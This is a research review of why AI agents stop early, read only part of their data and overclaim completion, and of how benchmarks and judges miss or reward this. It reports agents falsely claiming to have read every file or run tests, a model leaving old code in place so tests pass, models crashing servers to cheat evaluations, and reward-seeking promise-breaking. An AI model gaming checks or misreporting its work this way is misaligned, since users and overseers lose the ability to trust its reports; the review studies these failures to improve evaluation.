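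Anthropic also found a disclosure problem in a more realistic setting, where models solving problems on its internal systems could come across leaked answers. Even when explicitly told to report any leak, Claude Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the runs in which it had seen leaked information. When asked afterwards, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases. A user who doubts that an agent read all the files may therefore learn something by asking which ones it opened, though checking the trace is safer.

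Both sets of results could still reflect real progress. In about 3,200 simulated sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was much better than earlier models at disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour. On OverclaimBench, when its review was incomplete, it admitted this more often than any other model tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports fewer false claims of completion than in previous models, but its table of contents no longer lists a test of lazy investigation. OverclaimBench did not include the 5.1 models, so it doesn't show whether they also disclose unread files more often.

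### What final summaries leave out

In ordinary use, people often don't ask an agent how it scoped its work, and they may read only its final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with the recorded actions in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. They used a language model to split each message into claims, then matched the claims to tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

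This figure sounds worse than it is, because it mostly reflects how short the messages are. The median session had 59 actions, the median message made four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so even a perfectly accurate message could be matched to only 7% of the actions. "I read all 100 files" would count as a reference to one action, although it describes 100. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report mentioning every action would be as long as the log.

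A model also tried to reconstruct the types of action in each session from the final message alone. Its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Messages were about equally uninformative whether or not the agent had followed its plan. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the messages left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. A short summary is therefore not a sign that something went wrong, and a summary that lists no unread files doesn't mean the agent read them all.

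The study shows less about how often the messages were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported each claim, but when they checked 99 of its decisions by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, while the human check accepted 36%. The model estimated that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, but given this disagreement, they concluded only that the true figure is probably higher. The OverclaimBench judge's task was easier because it was given a list of the untouched files and no log search was needed.

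The claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected by hand resemble overclaims about unread files. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge code, when it had only inspected existing work. They suggest that the agents may have believed they had reached the state they described. Counts such as "modified 39 files" sometimes had no basis in the log.

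When an agent departed from its plan, its final message tended to resemble the plan more closely than what it had done. This could explain some false claims of full coverage. For example, an agent might plan to read 221 files, open 175, and then report that it read all 221. But the study didn't directly test claims about coverage. It sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, and compared their order, so an agent that read 175 files could look much the same as one that read 221.

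*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares what a reader can learn about the state of a task from an agent's reports with what the execution record shows. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded that it was inaccurate or unsupported. This method finds false reports without requiring a model to search the log, but it misses any that the user did not question. If an agent falsely claimed to have read all 100 payment files and the user believed it, that report would not be included.

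## Why agents stop early

An answer based on 100 rows looks the same whatever led to it. The agent may have taken a preview for the whole file, or its training may have favoured short runs. There are five main explanations, and more than one can be true. They differ in what should make an agent read on:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce early stopping |
|---|---|
| The tools make a part look like the whole | Return everything, or mark clearly what is missing |
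| Training favoured short runs | Train on longer ones |
| Training rewarded reports that looked complete | Grade the work as well as the report |
| The agent can't tell how much budget or time is left | Show it the remaining budget |
| Stopping is a sensible saving of effort | Make reading cheaper, or a right answer more valuable |

Experiments that make such changes are better evidence than an agent's own account of why it stopped, which may be a plausible guess.

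### Tools that make a part look like the whole

An agent sees only what its harness returns. If a tool prints 100 payments without indicating that there are 9,900 more, the model may reasonably assume it has them all. If this is why agents stop early, the same model should behave differently in another harness. In the studies of truncated output described earlier, agents followed up on the truncation more often when the harness added advice on how to recover the missing output, which fits this explanation.

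Harnesses also affect how long an agent works. In one experiment in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, agents received a compiled program with its documentation and had to write a program that behaved the same way. GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, although more turns don't necessarily mean more data covered.

A harness can discourage thorough reading through instructions that the user never sees. Smyth and colleagues cite a user's bug report that the version of Claude Code they tested instructed Claude Opus 5, and no other model, not to start subagents unless the user asked. Opus 5 started none in the main evaluation. When the researchers required subagents, it read 98.9% of the lines and reported 95.7% of the planted defects, compared with 87.3% and 69.7% when they prohibited subagents.

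Agents also stop early when their tools show them everything available. In OverclaimBench, the agents could list the files and had no misleading preview, yet Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs. Previews are a good explanation when an agent answers from the first rows of a table, but a poor one when it skips files it could see in a list.

### Training on short runs

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. If developers cap training runs at a few steps, only short runs can succeed, so the model may learn to finish quickly even when it is later allowed more steps. A single score at the end adds to the problem because it rewards every step of a successful run, including any careless ones.

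Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tested the effect of the cap. They trained Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to do tasks on simulated websites. Their method keeps the successful runs and trains the model to imitate them. For each run, it tries to increase

R × Σₜ log π(aₜ | what the agent had observed by step t)

where π is the probability that the model gives to its action aₜ, and R is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Every action in a run gets the same R. If an agent printed 100 rows, guessed and happened to be right, this method would teach it to guess again.

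With a cap of five steps, the agent learned quickly, but its performance then declined. It often ended tasks early in tests that allowed far more steps. Longer runs alone didn't solve the problem. In larger experiments, Shen and colleagues compared fixed caps of 10 and 30 steps with a cap that rose from 10 to 30 during training. The table gives success rates on two sets of web tasks:

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
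|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Cap of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Cap of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Cap rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, an agent capped at 10 steps used fewer steps as training went on, while one capped at 30 steps began to explore aimlessly. When a run is long and gets only one score at the end, the training method has trouble identifying which actions helped. Raising the cap during training let the agent learn simple tasks first and then use the extra steps to search and backtrack.

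This is good evidence that short training runs can cause early stopping, but weaker evidence that they do so in current commercial models, whose developers may train them on much longer tasks. Gemma was also already stopping too soon before any of this training. When the researchers asked the untrained agent to check again after it declared a task finished, its success rate on a WebArena sample rose from about 23% to at least 28%. In the SeekBench results described earlier, the agents trained with reinforcement learning answered prematurely less often than their base model. Reinforcement learning can therefore make agents stop earlier or later, depending on the tasks and the scoring.

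### Training that rewards looking finished

Graders may also reward a report that sounds complete even if the agent skipped some of the work. If so, agents would probably stop early most often on tasks that are hard to check, and would tend not to mention what they skipped.

Ryan Greenblatt describes this pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), based mainly on long, difficult tasks given to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agents often skipped the harder parts of a task and then presented it as finished. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to convert a code base to a different way of running tasks. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the change. In its report, it called this an "additive approach". When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

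Greenblatt calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects it comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check work in training. Greenblatt thinks it is more likely a collection of learned habits than a coherent goal, and saw no clear, obviously intentional lies from Anthropic's models. The link to training is a guess, and the evidence is one researcher's experience with unusually demanding tasks, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

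OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly explains that models can learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward. It reports that o3, an earlier model, sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. For GPT-5, OpenAI added training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On coding tasks with an obstacle, GPT-5 responded deceptively 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3. When browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3.

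The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training. The improvement also didn't extend to every kind of unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models misled users in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. OpenAI's training tasks contained an obstacle that the model had to disclose, whereas in a file review nothing stops the agent from opening another file.

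An agent could also make a false report because it lost track of what it had read. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted that work was missing when asked, so they often still had access to that information, but this doesn't show why they left it out of their reports. Agents also sometimes underrate their work. In *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, Claude Opus 5, when asked, rated its finished programs 11 to 15 points too low.

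### Two readings of the same behaviour

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways in which training could produce agents that aim to make their work look finished. One is specification gaming, in which the reward is flawed. A grader that sees only the final report gives high marks to reports that describe skipped work as done, and the model learns to write such reports.

In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is accurate on every training task, but the model learns the wrong goal because the tasks are too easy to reveal the difference between that goal and the right one. Suppose every training file had 50 rows. An agent that printed up to 100 rows and reported checking the whole file would always be right, so it would score the same as an agent that had learned to check whole files. Given a file of 10,000 payments, it would print only 100 and still report checking them all.

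Both readings predict the same answer about the payments file, so testing the finished model can't separate them. Researchers would have to vary the training. They could train several copies of one model to review folders, then test each copy on long folders that it hadn't seen:

- One copy trains on long folders with a grader that sees only the report. A second trains on the same folders with a grader that also checks the trace. If only the first learns to make false claims, the flawed reward is the cause, which is specification gaming.
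- Another copy trains only on folders short enough that it always reads everything. Its grader checks the trace and never rewards a false claim. If this copy still claims to have read long folders in full after reading part of them, the cause is goal misgeneralisation.

Both could happen. Smyth and colleagues did not run a causal test, so their results fit either reading.

A different experiment can test whether a finished model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who preferred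 completing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

The researchers used checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from an o3 run without safety training. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the grader's description therefore grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

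Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They gave the grader and another party opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models had inferred that everyone shared a preference the documents attributed to one party. The same design could be used to study partial reading. One copy of a model could be given documents describing graders that read only final reports, and a second copy could be given documents describing graders that compare reports with traces. If the first copy opened fewer files or made more false claims, its behaviour would depend on what it expected graders to check. But this wouldn't show whether a flawed reward or overly easy tasks had caused that dependence.

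### Poor awareness of budget and time

An agent may stop because it doesn't take into account how much more it could do, in which case showing it the remaining budget should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), using agents that searched the web to answer difficult questions. When they raised the limit on each tool from 30 to 100 calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average number of searches rose only from 13.8 to 14.2. It stopped because it judged that its answer was sufficient or that it was stuck, although it had plenty of budget and room in its context window.

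The researchers then added a tracker that showed the used and remaining calls after each tool response. With a limit of 100 calls, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.6%, and the gains for two other models were similarly small. The tracker also came with advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, which may account for some of the improvement. With a limit of ten calls per tool, the agent with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as the agent without it at a limit of 100, while making 40% fewer searches, so the tracker didn't help only by making agents search more.

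Agents also predict poorly how long they will take. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* tested them on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 predicted about three times the actual duration, and GPT-5.6 Sol about seven times. An agent that expects a task to take hours might limit its effort, but the experiments give little evidence that this determines when it stops. The models made similar predictions in Claude Code and Codex, even though GPT-5.6 took far more turns in Claude Code. After finishing a task, agents could estimate the elapsed time to within a few percentage points if they still had their session and tools, partly because tool outputs contain timestamps.

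Budget information can also make agents stop sooner. Greenblatt found that agents used a budget as an excuse to stop and sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist. Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window filled up, so it was probably sensitive to that limit. Greenblatt suggests that training may have penalised long runs, or failed those that overran the window. A budget display might therefore encourage one agent to continue and another to stop.

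### A reasonable saving of effort

If agents stop when the benefit of another call would not justify the time and compute, they should read more when reading takes little of either or when an error would be serious. They should also abandon tasks they are unlikely to complete.

Stopping sooner can save enough time to justify a lower score. In the program-writing experiment, GPT-5.5 in Codex passed 60.5% of the tests after an average of 17.5 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 65.1% after 85 minutes. Some users would accept a score about five points lower to get the result in about a fifth of the time. Extra steps can also make results worse. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the agent trained with the rising cap succeeded on only 45.2% of GitHub tasks, compared with 70.9% for the agent with the 10-step cap. The rising-cap agent sometimes left the site to search elsewhere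 when a built-in filter would have worked.

Agents' behaviour on failing tasks is harder to explain simply as saving effort. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded runs by five models on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the same model whether it could still finish within a budget. On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

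Stopping each run when the model first judged the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that was conserving effort should have tended to stop at that point. However, the models made these predictions during replays, and the original runs had no budget limit. The results therefore show poor judgment about hopeless tasks more directly than they show how an agent would behave if each step used up a limited budget.

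Lin and colleagues also found that models usually underestimated how much of the budget they still needed. That could contribute to both mistakes, because an agent that thinks it is nearly done might continue with a hopeless repair or submit a file review too soon. The overlong time predictions may not conflict with this finding, since they were in minutes and were made before the work began.

Saving effort is an especially weak explanation for the payments file, because one short script can count every status. Running it takes about as much effort as printing 100 rows and returns less text. The explanation is more plausible for 240 proofs, because the model has to read each one. Even then, saving effort could justify reading fewer proofs, but not claiming to have read them all.

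### Getting agents to continue

One experiment tested whether agents could do better with more of the resources they already had. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would lead another model to compose poems a hidden judge would score highly. It could request a limited number of the judge's scores to test its ideas as it worked. When the limit was higher, it used more scores but a smaller share of those available.

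The researchers told the agent in its prompt that near-perfect results were possible and gave it general advice on testing ideas. They also added handoffs, in which a fresh copy of the model took over with the saved files and a summary whenever the agent submitted. Together, these changes roughly doubled the final result. The new prompt alone helped the agent learn more from each score without using more scores, while the handoffs kept the work going longer.

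Forcing the agent to continue was less effective. When the harness rejected submissions until 95% of the budget was gone, the agent used up scores by retesting old instructions in large batches. When the harness repeatedly prompted it to work harder, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas. On average, those runs had more than half of their budget left.

A fresh copy of the same model could improve the work, which suggests that the first agent had not reached the limit of its ability when it stopped. The results also suggest that a long history in the context window can make an agent stop sooner, which would fit Greenblatt's observation that early stopping became more common late in a session. But the task rewarded gradual improvement, so the results may not apply to a question with a definite answer. For example, if the first agent wrote in its summary that every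 payment was approved, a fresh copy might accept that without checking.

### Whether agents lack the ability

Lack of technical skill can't explain why a current frontier model would answer after reading only 100 payments. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that frontier models solved 17-hour tasks half the time in measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model that can do such work can count the values in a column. Lack of skill could still explain errors by small or older models, and errors about proofs, which a model may misread even with the whole file in context.

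Judging whether work is finished is a separate skill from doing it. Across the models and tasks in *BAGEN*, task success correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with the quality of budget estimates. In the program-writing experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes rated its work in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50. In OverclaimBench, more capable models were no more candid about unread files.

This kind of judgment can improve with training, at least on a narrow task. Lin and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on examples from a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run could still succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, which suggests that the model had lacked practice more than ability. But trained budget estimators kept only 17% to 36% of their original score when tested on a different task. Training on a puzzle may therefore not teach a model to recognise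 that 100 approved payments are too few.

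## How evaluations miss or reward partial inspection

Suppose a benchmark has 100 yes-or-no questions, each about a different data file, and gives one point for each correct answer. The first rows point to the right answer in 70 files and the wrong one in 30, so an agent that reads only those rows scores 70. An agent that computes over every row scores 95, because its code goes wrong on five files. If the benchmark's designers deduct 0.30 points for each full computation to discourage waste, the second agent loses 30 points and scores 65, below the agent that read only the first rows.

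| | Reads only the head | Computes over every row |
|---|---|---|
| One point per correct answer | 70 | 95 |
| Same, minus 0.30 per full computation | 70 | 65 |
| Same, minus one point per wrong answer as well | 40 | 60 |

The penalty for computation puts the less thorough agent ahead because it exceeds the 0.25 points per task that the computation gains. If the computation really burdened the user that much, the less thorough agent would deserve its lead, but counting one column of a payments file uses almost no resources. Taking a point off for each wrong answer puts the thorough agent back in front, since it makes 25 fewer mistakes.

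*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents that answer questions about video. The agents can answer at once or use a tool first, for example to zoom in. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses η. If a tool that costs c raises the chance of a correct answer from p₀ to p, using it earns less on average than guessing whenever

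p − p₀ < c / (1 + η)

In the example above, the left side is 0.25. The right side is 0.30 if there is no penalty for wrong answers, and 0.15 if each one loses a point.

The effect gets worse if developers use the same scores for training. A common method has the model attempt a task several times and makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely. Say half of the attempts answer from the head of the data and average 0.70, while the other half compute the answer from all of it and average 0.65. The computing attempts fall 0.025 below the group's mean, so the model learns to compute less often. Once nine attempts in ten answer from the head, the shortfall is 0.045, so training discourages each computing attempt more strongly as such attempts become rarer.

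### What the final answer conceals

Even without the charge, a score of 70 wouldn't show how an agent worked. An agent that computed over every row but used the wrong query in 30 tasks would also score 70. Outcome-only scoring grades only the final answer or end state, so it doesn't distinguish between the two agents.

*DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science work on a real computer, lets an agent use any available application and checks its output with a Python program. This scoring gives full credit to unusual but valid methods, which is a good reason to use it, but it also gives full credit to lucky guesses.

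Repeated runs don't necessarily reveal that an agent guessed from part of the data. Some benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent gets right in all of five attempts. An agent that reads only the first rows and always gives the same answer will get the same 70% of tasks right every time, so it still scores 70%. If an agent that reads all the data makes random errors, with a 5% chance on each attempt, its score falls from 95% to about 77%. Its lead shrinks from 25 points to seven.

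Traces of successful runs can show problems that the outcome doesn't. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score and found that the model broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). That doesn't mean 83% of the successes were undeserved, because one very common violation, writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, often makes no difference to the result.

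*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task improperly, and reports that this was the dominant failure mode in its tests. But it acknowledges that an audit of behaviour can't detect an agent that reaches a correct output through flawed inference. An agent that prints 100 approved payments and assumes the rest are approved too breaks no rule unless one requires it to check every row.

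### Questions that don't need the whole file

Models can answer some benchmark questions without any data. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions from three data-analysis benchmarks without the data files. Average accuracy fell by 40.5% on QRData, 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 86.8% on DAEval. If every question had required its file, the models should have done no better than chance. Nie and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the material in training, or relied on patterns in the questions and general knowledge of the subject.

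They then removed every question that at least three of five models could answer without the file. On QRData, this lowered the models' accuracy by up to about 21% relative to their earlier scores. The filter still keeps questions that need only the first few rows. An evaluator could remove those too by giving the five models the first 100 rows and no tools. In the worked example, that would remove the 70 easy tasks and leave the 30 in which the first rows are misleading. An agent that relied on those rows would then score zero, but one that always answered the opposite of what they suggest would get full marks, so the benchmark also needs files whose first rows point to the right answer.

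Nie and colleagues also found agents submitting the first solution that worked. On a set of hard prediction contests, most models produced a valid submission more than 60% of the time, but almost none would have won a medal. GPT-5.1, at high reasoning effort, submitted valid work in 85.7% of the contests and reached medal level in 4.8%. Technical obstacles such as missing software libraries, not just premature submission, contributed to the low medal rate. These agents would have scored well on a benchmark that counted only valid submissions.

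Files can also be too uniform, as with SleuthBench's shuffled rows. If the important rows are always near the top, an agent that reads only the top will do well throughout the benchmark.

Evaluators often hold some tasks back to check that an agent hasn't merely adapted to the ones it practised on. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that this doesn't help if the held-back tasks have the same layout. They studied coding agents that repeatedly rewrite a harness to raise its benchmark score. One benchmark, OfficeQA, asks about 697 US Treasury documents. When these documents state a unit, such as millions of dollars, the next line of text begins a table 95.2% of the time. A coding agent could therefore raise the score by adding an instruction for the model to look for units just above a table. The instruction would also work on new OfficeQA questions, but might fail on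 documents from elsewhere.

### Judges that stop early

When no program can check an answer, such as a written brief on a folder of files, evaluators often use another model as the judge. A judge that receives only the brief can't tell whether a claim to have read every file is true. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do better with tools that let them check the work. They collected 516 runs on 155 tasks involving web searches, files, databases and office software. For all but the search tasks, they restored the files, database or desktop to the state the agent had left it in, so the judge could inspect the result.

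Tools raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.13, but only to 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a judge's "success" verdicts that are right with the share of real successes that it recognises. To limit cost, Shi and colleagues gave tools to only two models, GPT-5 mini at low effort and DeepSeek-V3.2, so stronger judges might do better. In the office tasks, the researchers deliberately included long successes and short failures, because successful runs usually have fewer steps and a judge could otherwise have scored well by favouring short runs.

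A judge with tools can make the same mistake as the agent it is judging. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to analyse a database of 300,024 employees. The agent created its own tables with 12 rows and analysed those instead. The researchers had the same model judge how complete the work was, once without a hint and once with a false note that a senior expert had found it complete.

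| | No note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 30 | 11 |
| Largest table the judge counted | 300,024 rows | 12 rows |
| Completeness rating | 25% | 95% |

Both runs began by listing the tables, including the real ones. With the note, the judge noticed that the agent seemed to have created the data itself, but called this a minor concern. The verdict was premature, because one query on the real employee table would have revealed the problem.

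The notes usually misled the strongest judges in a different way from this case. Across five datasets and four judges, a false note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. For the two Claude judges, 67% and 75% of these reversals happened after the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then abandoned it in favour of the note. They also reversed correct verdicts more often in runs where they had investigated longer, so requiring a minimum number of tool calls would probably not have helped.

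Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to notes from earlier reviews cut its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the notes led the model to correct, from 30% to 12%. An agent's own confident report might similarly sway a judge, but Brown and colleagues tested only notes that someone other than the agent had written about the work.

### Charging for extra checks

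Several benchmarks and training methods favour agents that use fewer steps. *RideWay* (2026) gives a successful run a score of

exp(−(a × excess tool calls + b × excess turns))

where a turn is an exchange with the user. It estimates a and b from people's choices between pairs of successful runs on the same task. This is better than picking the penalties arbitrarily, and *RideWay* notes that an extra tool call may verify something useful. But if two agents give the same correct answer and only one of them checked it, the one that checked can get the lower score.

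*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) likewise discounts the value of a correct answer for the exploration that preceded it, which can include queries on a data file. The harm depends on the size of the discount. In the worked example, the thorough agent would keep its lead unless the discount for its computation exceeded about 26% of a correct answer's value.

Efficiency rankings can also differ sharply from accuracy rankings. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tested whether agents could find the item that someone was referring to in a conversation. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, partly because it kept finding the right items late in its searches, after several other agents had stopped making progress. It also made the most unnecessary calls, averaging 6.27 per solved task. Grok 4.1 averaged 0.38, but that figure excludes the tasks it failed, including any where it stopped searching too soon.

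Deciding afterwards which steps were unnecessary also has a problem. *JET* (2026), which covers questions about code repositories, makes the agent answer after every step and scores each answer against a reference. It treats the earliest step with the highest score as the point where the agent had enough information, and counts every later step as over-exploration. This can identify real waste, because agents often kept searching long after their answers had stopped improving.

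For yes-or-no questions about payments, however, the method would treat a correct answer as a sign that the agent had read enough. Suppose the agent is asked whether all 10,000 payments are approved, and they are. If it printed 100 rows, it would answer "yes", which matches the reference, so running a script to check the other 9,900 rows would count as over-exploration. A model trained on runs cut off at that point would learn to answer from the first rows alone. Questions about code usually call for a longer explanation, which is harder to get right by luck.

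### Tight budgets

A usage limit can reward partial inspection, as a usage penalty can, if a thorough agent reaches the limit before it answers. An agent that tries to read all 240 proofs might reach the limit after 150 and score nothing, while one that reads five and guesses is sometimes right.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports how scores changed when evaluators raised the limit on the number of tokens an agent could use on each task. Raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. Around 8% of AISI's own cybersecurity tasks were solved only with a limit of ten million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert roughly 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

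The token limit cuts off long tasks first, because agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. At an 80% success rate, one recent model could handle cybersecurity tasks of about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about four hours with 50 million. AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the budget runs out. It recommends reporting how performance changes with the budget instead of a single figure.

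More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a set of health-care tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where agents could check their own work, for instance by running code. We can also learn little from these results about agents that stop voluntarily. Raising a limit gives a thorough agent a fairer score, but it won't make a hasty agent read further. In the budget experiment described earlier, a higher limit barely changed how much Gemini 2.5 Pro searched.

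### Free guesses

If the benchmark in the worked example allowed a second attempt after a wrong answer, the agent that reads only the head could score 100. It would answer from the head and then switch its answer on the 30 tasks it got wrong.

In November 2025, about 150 people used AI agents to answer business questions in *America's Next Top Modeler* (2025), a Theory Ventures contest in San Francisco. The data included tables, system logs and 750,000 PDFs. Participants could submit as many answers as they liked, with no penalty for wrong ones. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Real Data Science*, by hugobowne, reports that the organiser, Bryan Bischof, regards this as a design flaw. The most successful participants guided coding agents by hand and made many attempts. Bischof thinks a deduction for wrong answers would have forced them to build in checks before submitting.

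Even with unlimited attempts, the median score was only 23 out of 65. The questions called for precise answers, such as a product code with a percentage, which are much harder to guess than "yes" or "no". Bischof believes that nobody solved one question, which required checking every PDF for a particular item and adding up a number from each document that contained it.

### What traces can reveal

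Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that a score alone can't support the conclusions people draw from it. It may overstate or understate what the agent can do, fail to predict how useful the agent will be in practice, or conceal harmful actions. They collected cases in which reading the logs, or traces, changed the interpretation of a result:

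| Apparent result | What the agent or grader had done |
|---|---|
| The agent fixed a bug | The agent found the fix in a later version of the code |
| The agent reproduced a figure from a scientific paper | The agent read text files and didn't run the scripts |
| Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at reproducing research | The grader was too strict, which understated accuracy by 17% |
| Web agents answered research questions | The agents found the benchmark's answers online |

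The scientific figure is the closest to partial inspection, because the agent skipped the work that was supposed to produce the result.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found flaws in 25. For example, some answer keys contradicted the airline's policy, and some instructions were ambiguous. Without the flawed tasks, the share of tasks that agents completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. This implies that agents had completed less than 2% of the flawed tasks in all five attempts. The researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, which could have exaggerated the increase, but an earlier review by Amazon researchers had flagged 20 of the same 25 tasks.

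AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models attempting cybersecurity tasks, each of which required finding a hidden string of text. One model called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to send refusals. It did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate was a poor measure of its ability. The reviewers also looked for very short transcripts, which could have indicated a correct guess or broken grading, and found none. A similar search could find data-analysis runs in which the agent previewed a file and answered straight away.

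The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used models to search its own transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. In the 4.8% case, agents crashed a server instead of exploiting the vulnerability specified in the task.

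A search for familiar kinds of cheating could miss an agent that reads only the first rows of the data, because it hasn't looked up an answer or tampered with the grading. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a broader approach, in which reviewer models are given the intended solution and flag any successful run that differs from it. If the intended solution to the payments question is to count every row by status, a reviewer model would flag a run that prints 100 rows and answers correctly. The method also flags valid alternative solutions, so CAISI's staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI and others on how to build and validate such tools.

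### Tests that expose partial reading

Evaluators can also design files that distinguish the two agents by their answers alone. For example, an evaluator can copy the payments file that has ten unapproved payments and change those ten so that all 10,000 payments in the copy are approved. The first 8,000 rows of the two files are identical. If the ten payments are marked "declined" in the original, even the file sizes match, because "approved" and "declined" have the same number of letters. The evaluator asks about each file in a separate session and gives credit only if both answers are right.

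An agent that reads only the head sees the same text in both files. If it is deterministic, it gives the same answer for both, so it never gets both right. If it answers "yes" at random with probability q, its chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. It would pass five pairs in a row about one time in a thousand at best. The thorough agent, with a 5% error rate on each file, would pass about 90% of the pairs. Always answering the opposite of what the head suggests also fails here, because it gives the same answer for both files.

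*Choosing What to Observe* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in how many reads the agent has left, instead of in the data. In each task, a form has two price tables and a field showing which table applies. With two reads left, the agent should read the field and then the correct table. With one read left, the field is useless because it contains no price. In the paper's version, where the answers are yes or no, reading only the field gives a 50% chance of being right, and reading one of the tables gives 75%.

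Five open-weight models each faced 40 such pairs, and none ever switched correctly. Most chose the field nearly every time, whatever the budget, so they looked like good planners when they had two reads left. Some current models can switch correctly. GPT-5 mini did so in all 48 pairs of a similar test. GPT-4.1 did so in 44 of 48 pairs when it received only a text description of the layout, but in none when it also received an image.

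A single pair of payments files doesn't prove that an agent checked every row, because an agent that printed the first and last 100 could pass if a decisive row was at the very end. Evaluators can catch this by moving the row. The table shows the chance that different agents would find a single unapproved payment in a file of 10,000:

| What the agent does | Row 50 | Row 1,500 | Row 5,000 | Row 9,950 |
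|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the first 100 rows | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prints the first and last 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads in order and stops at row 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
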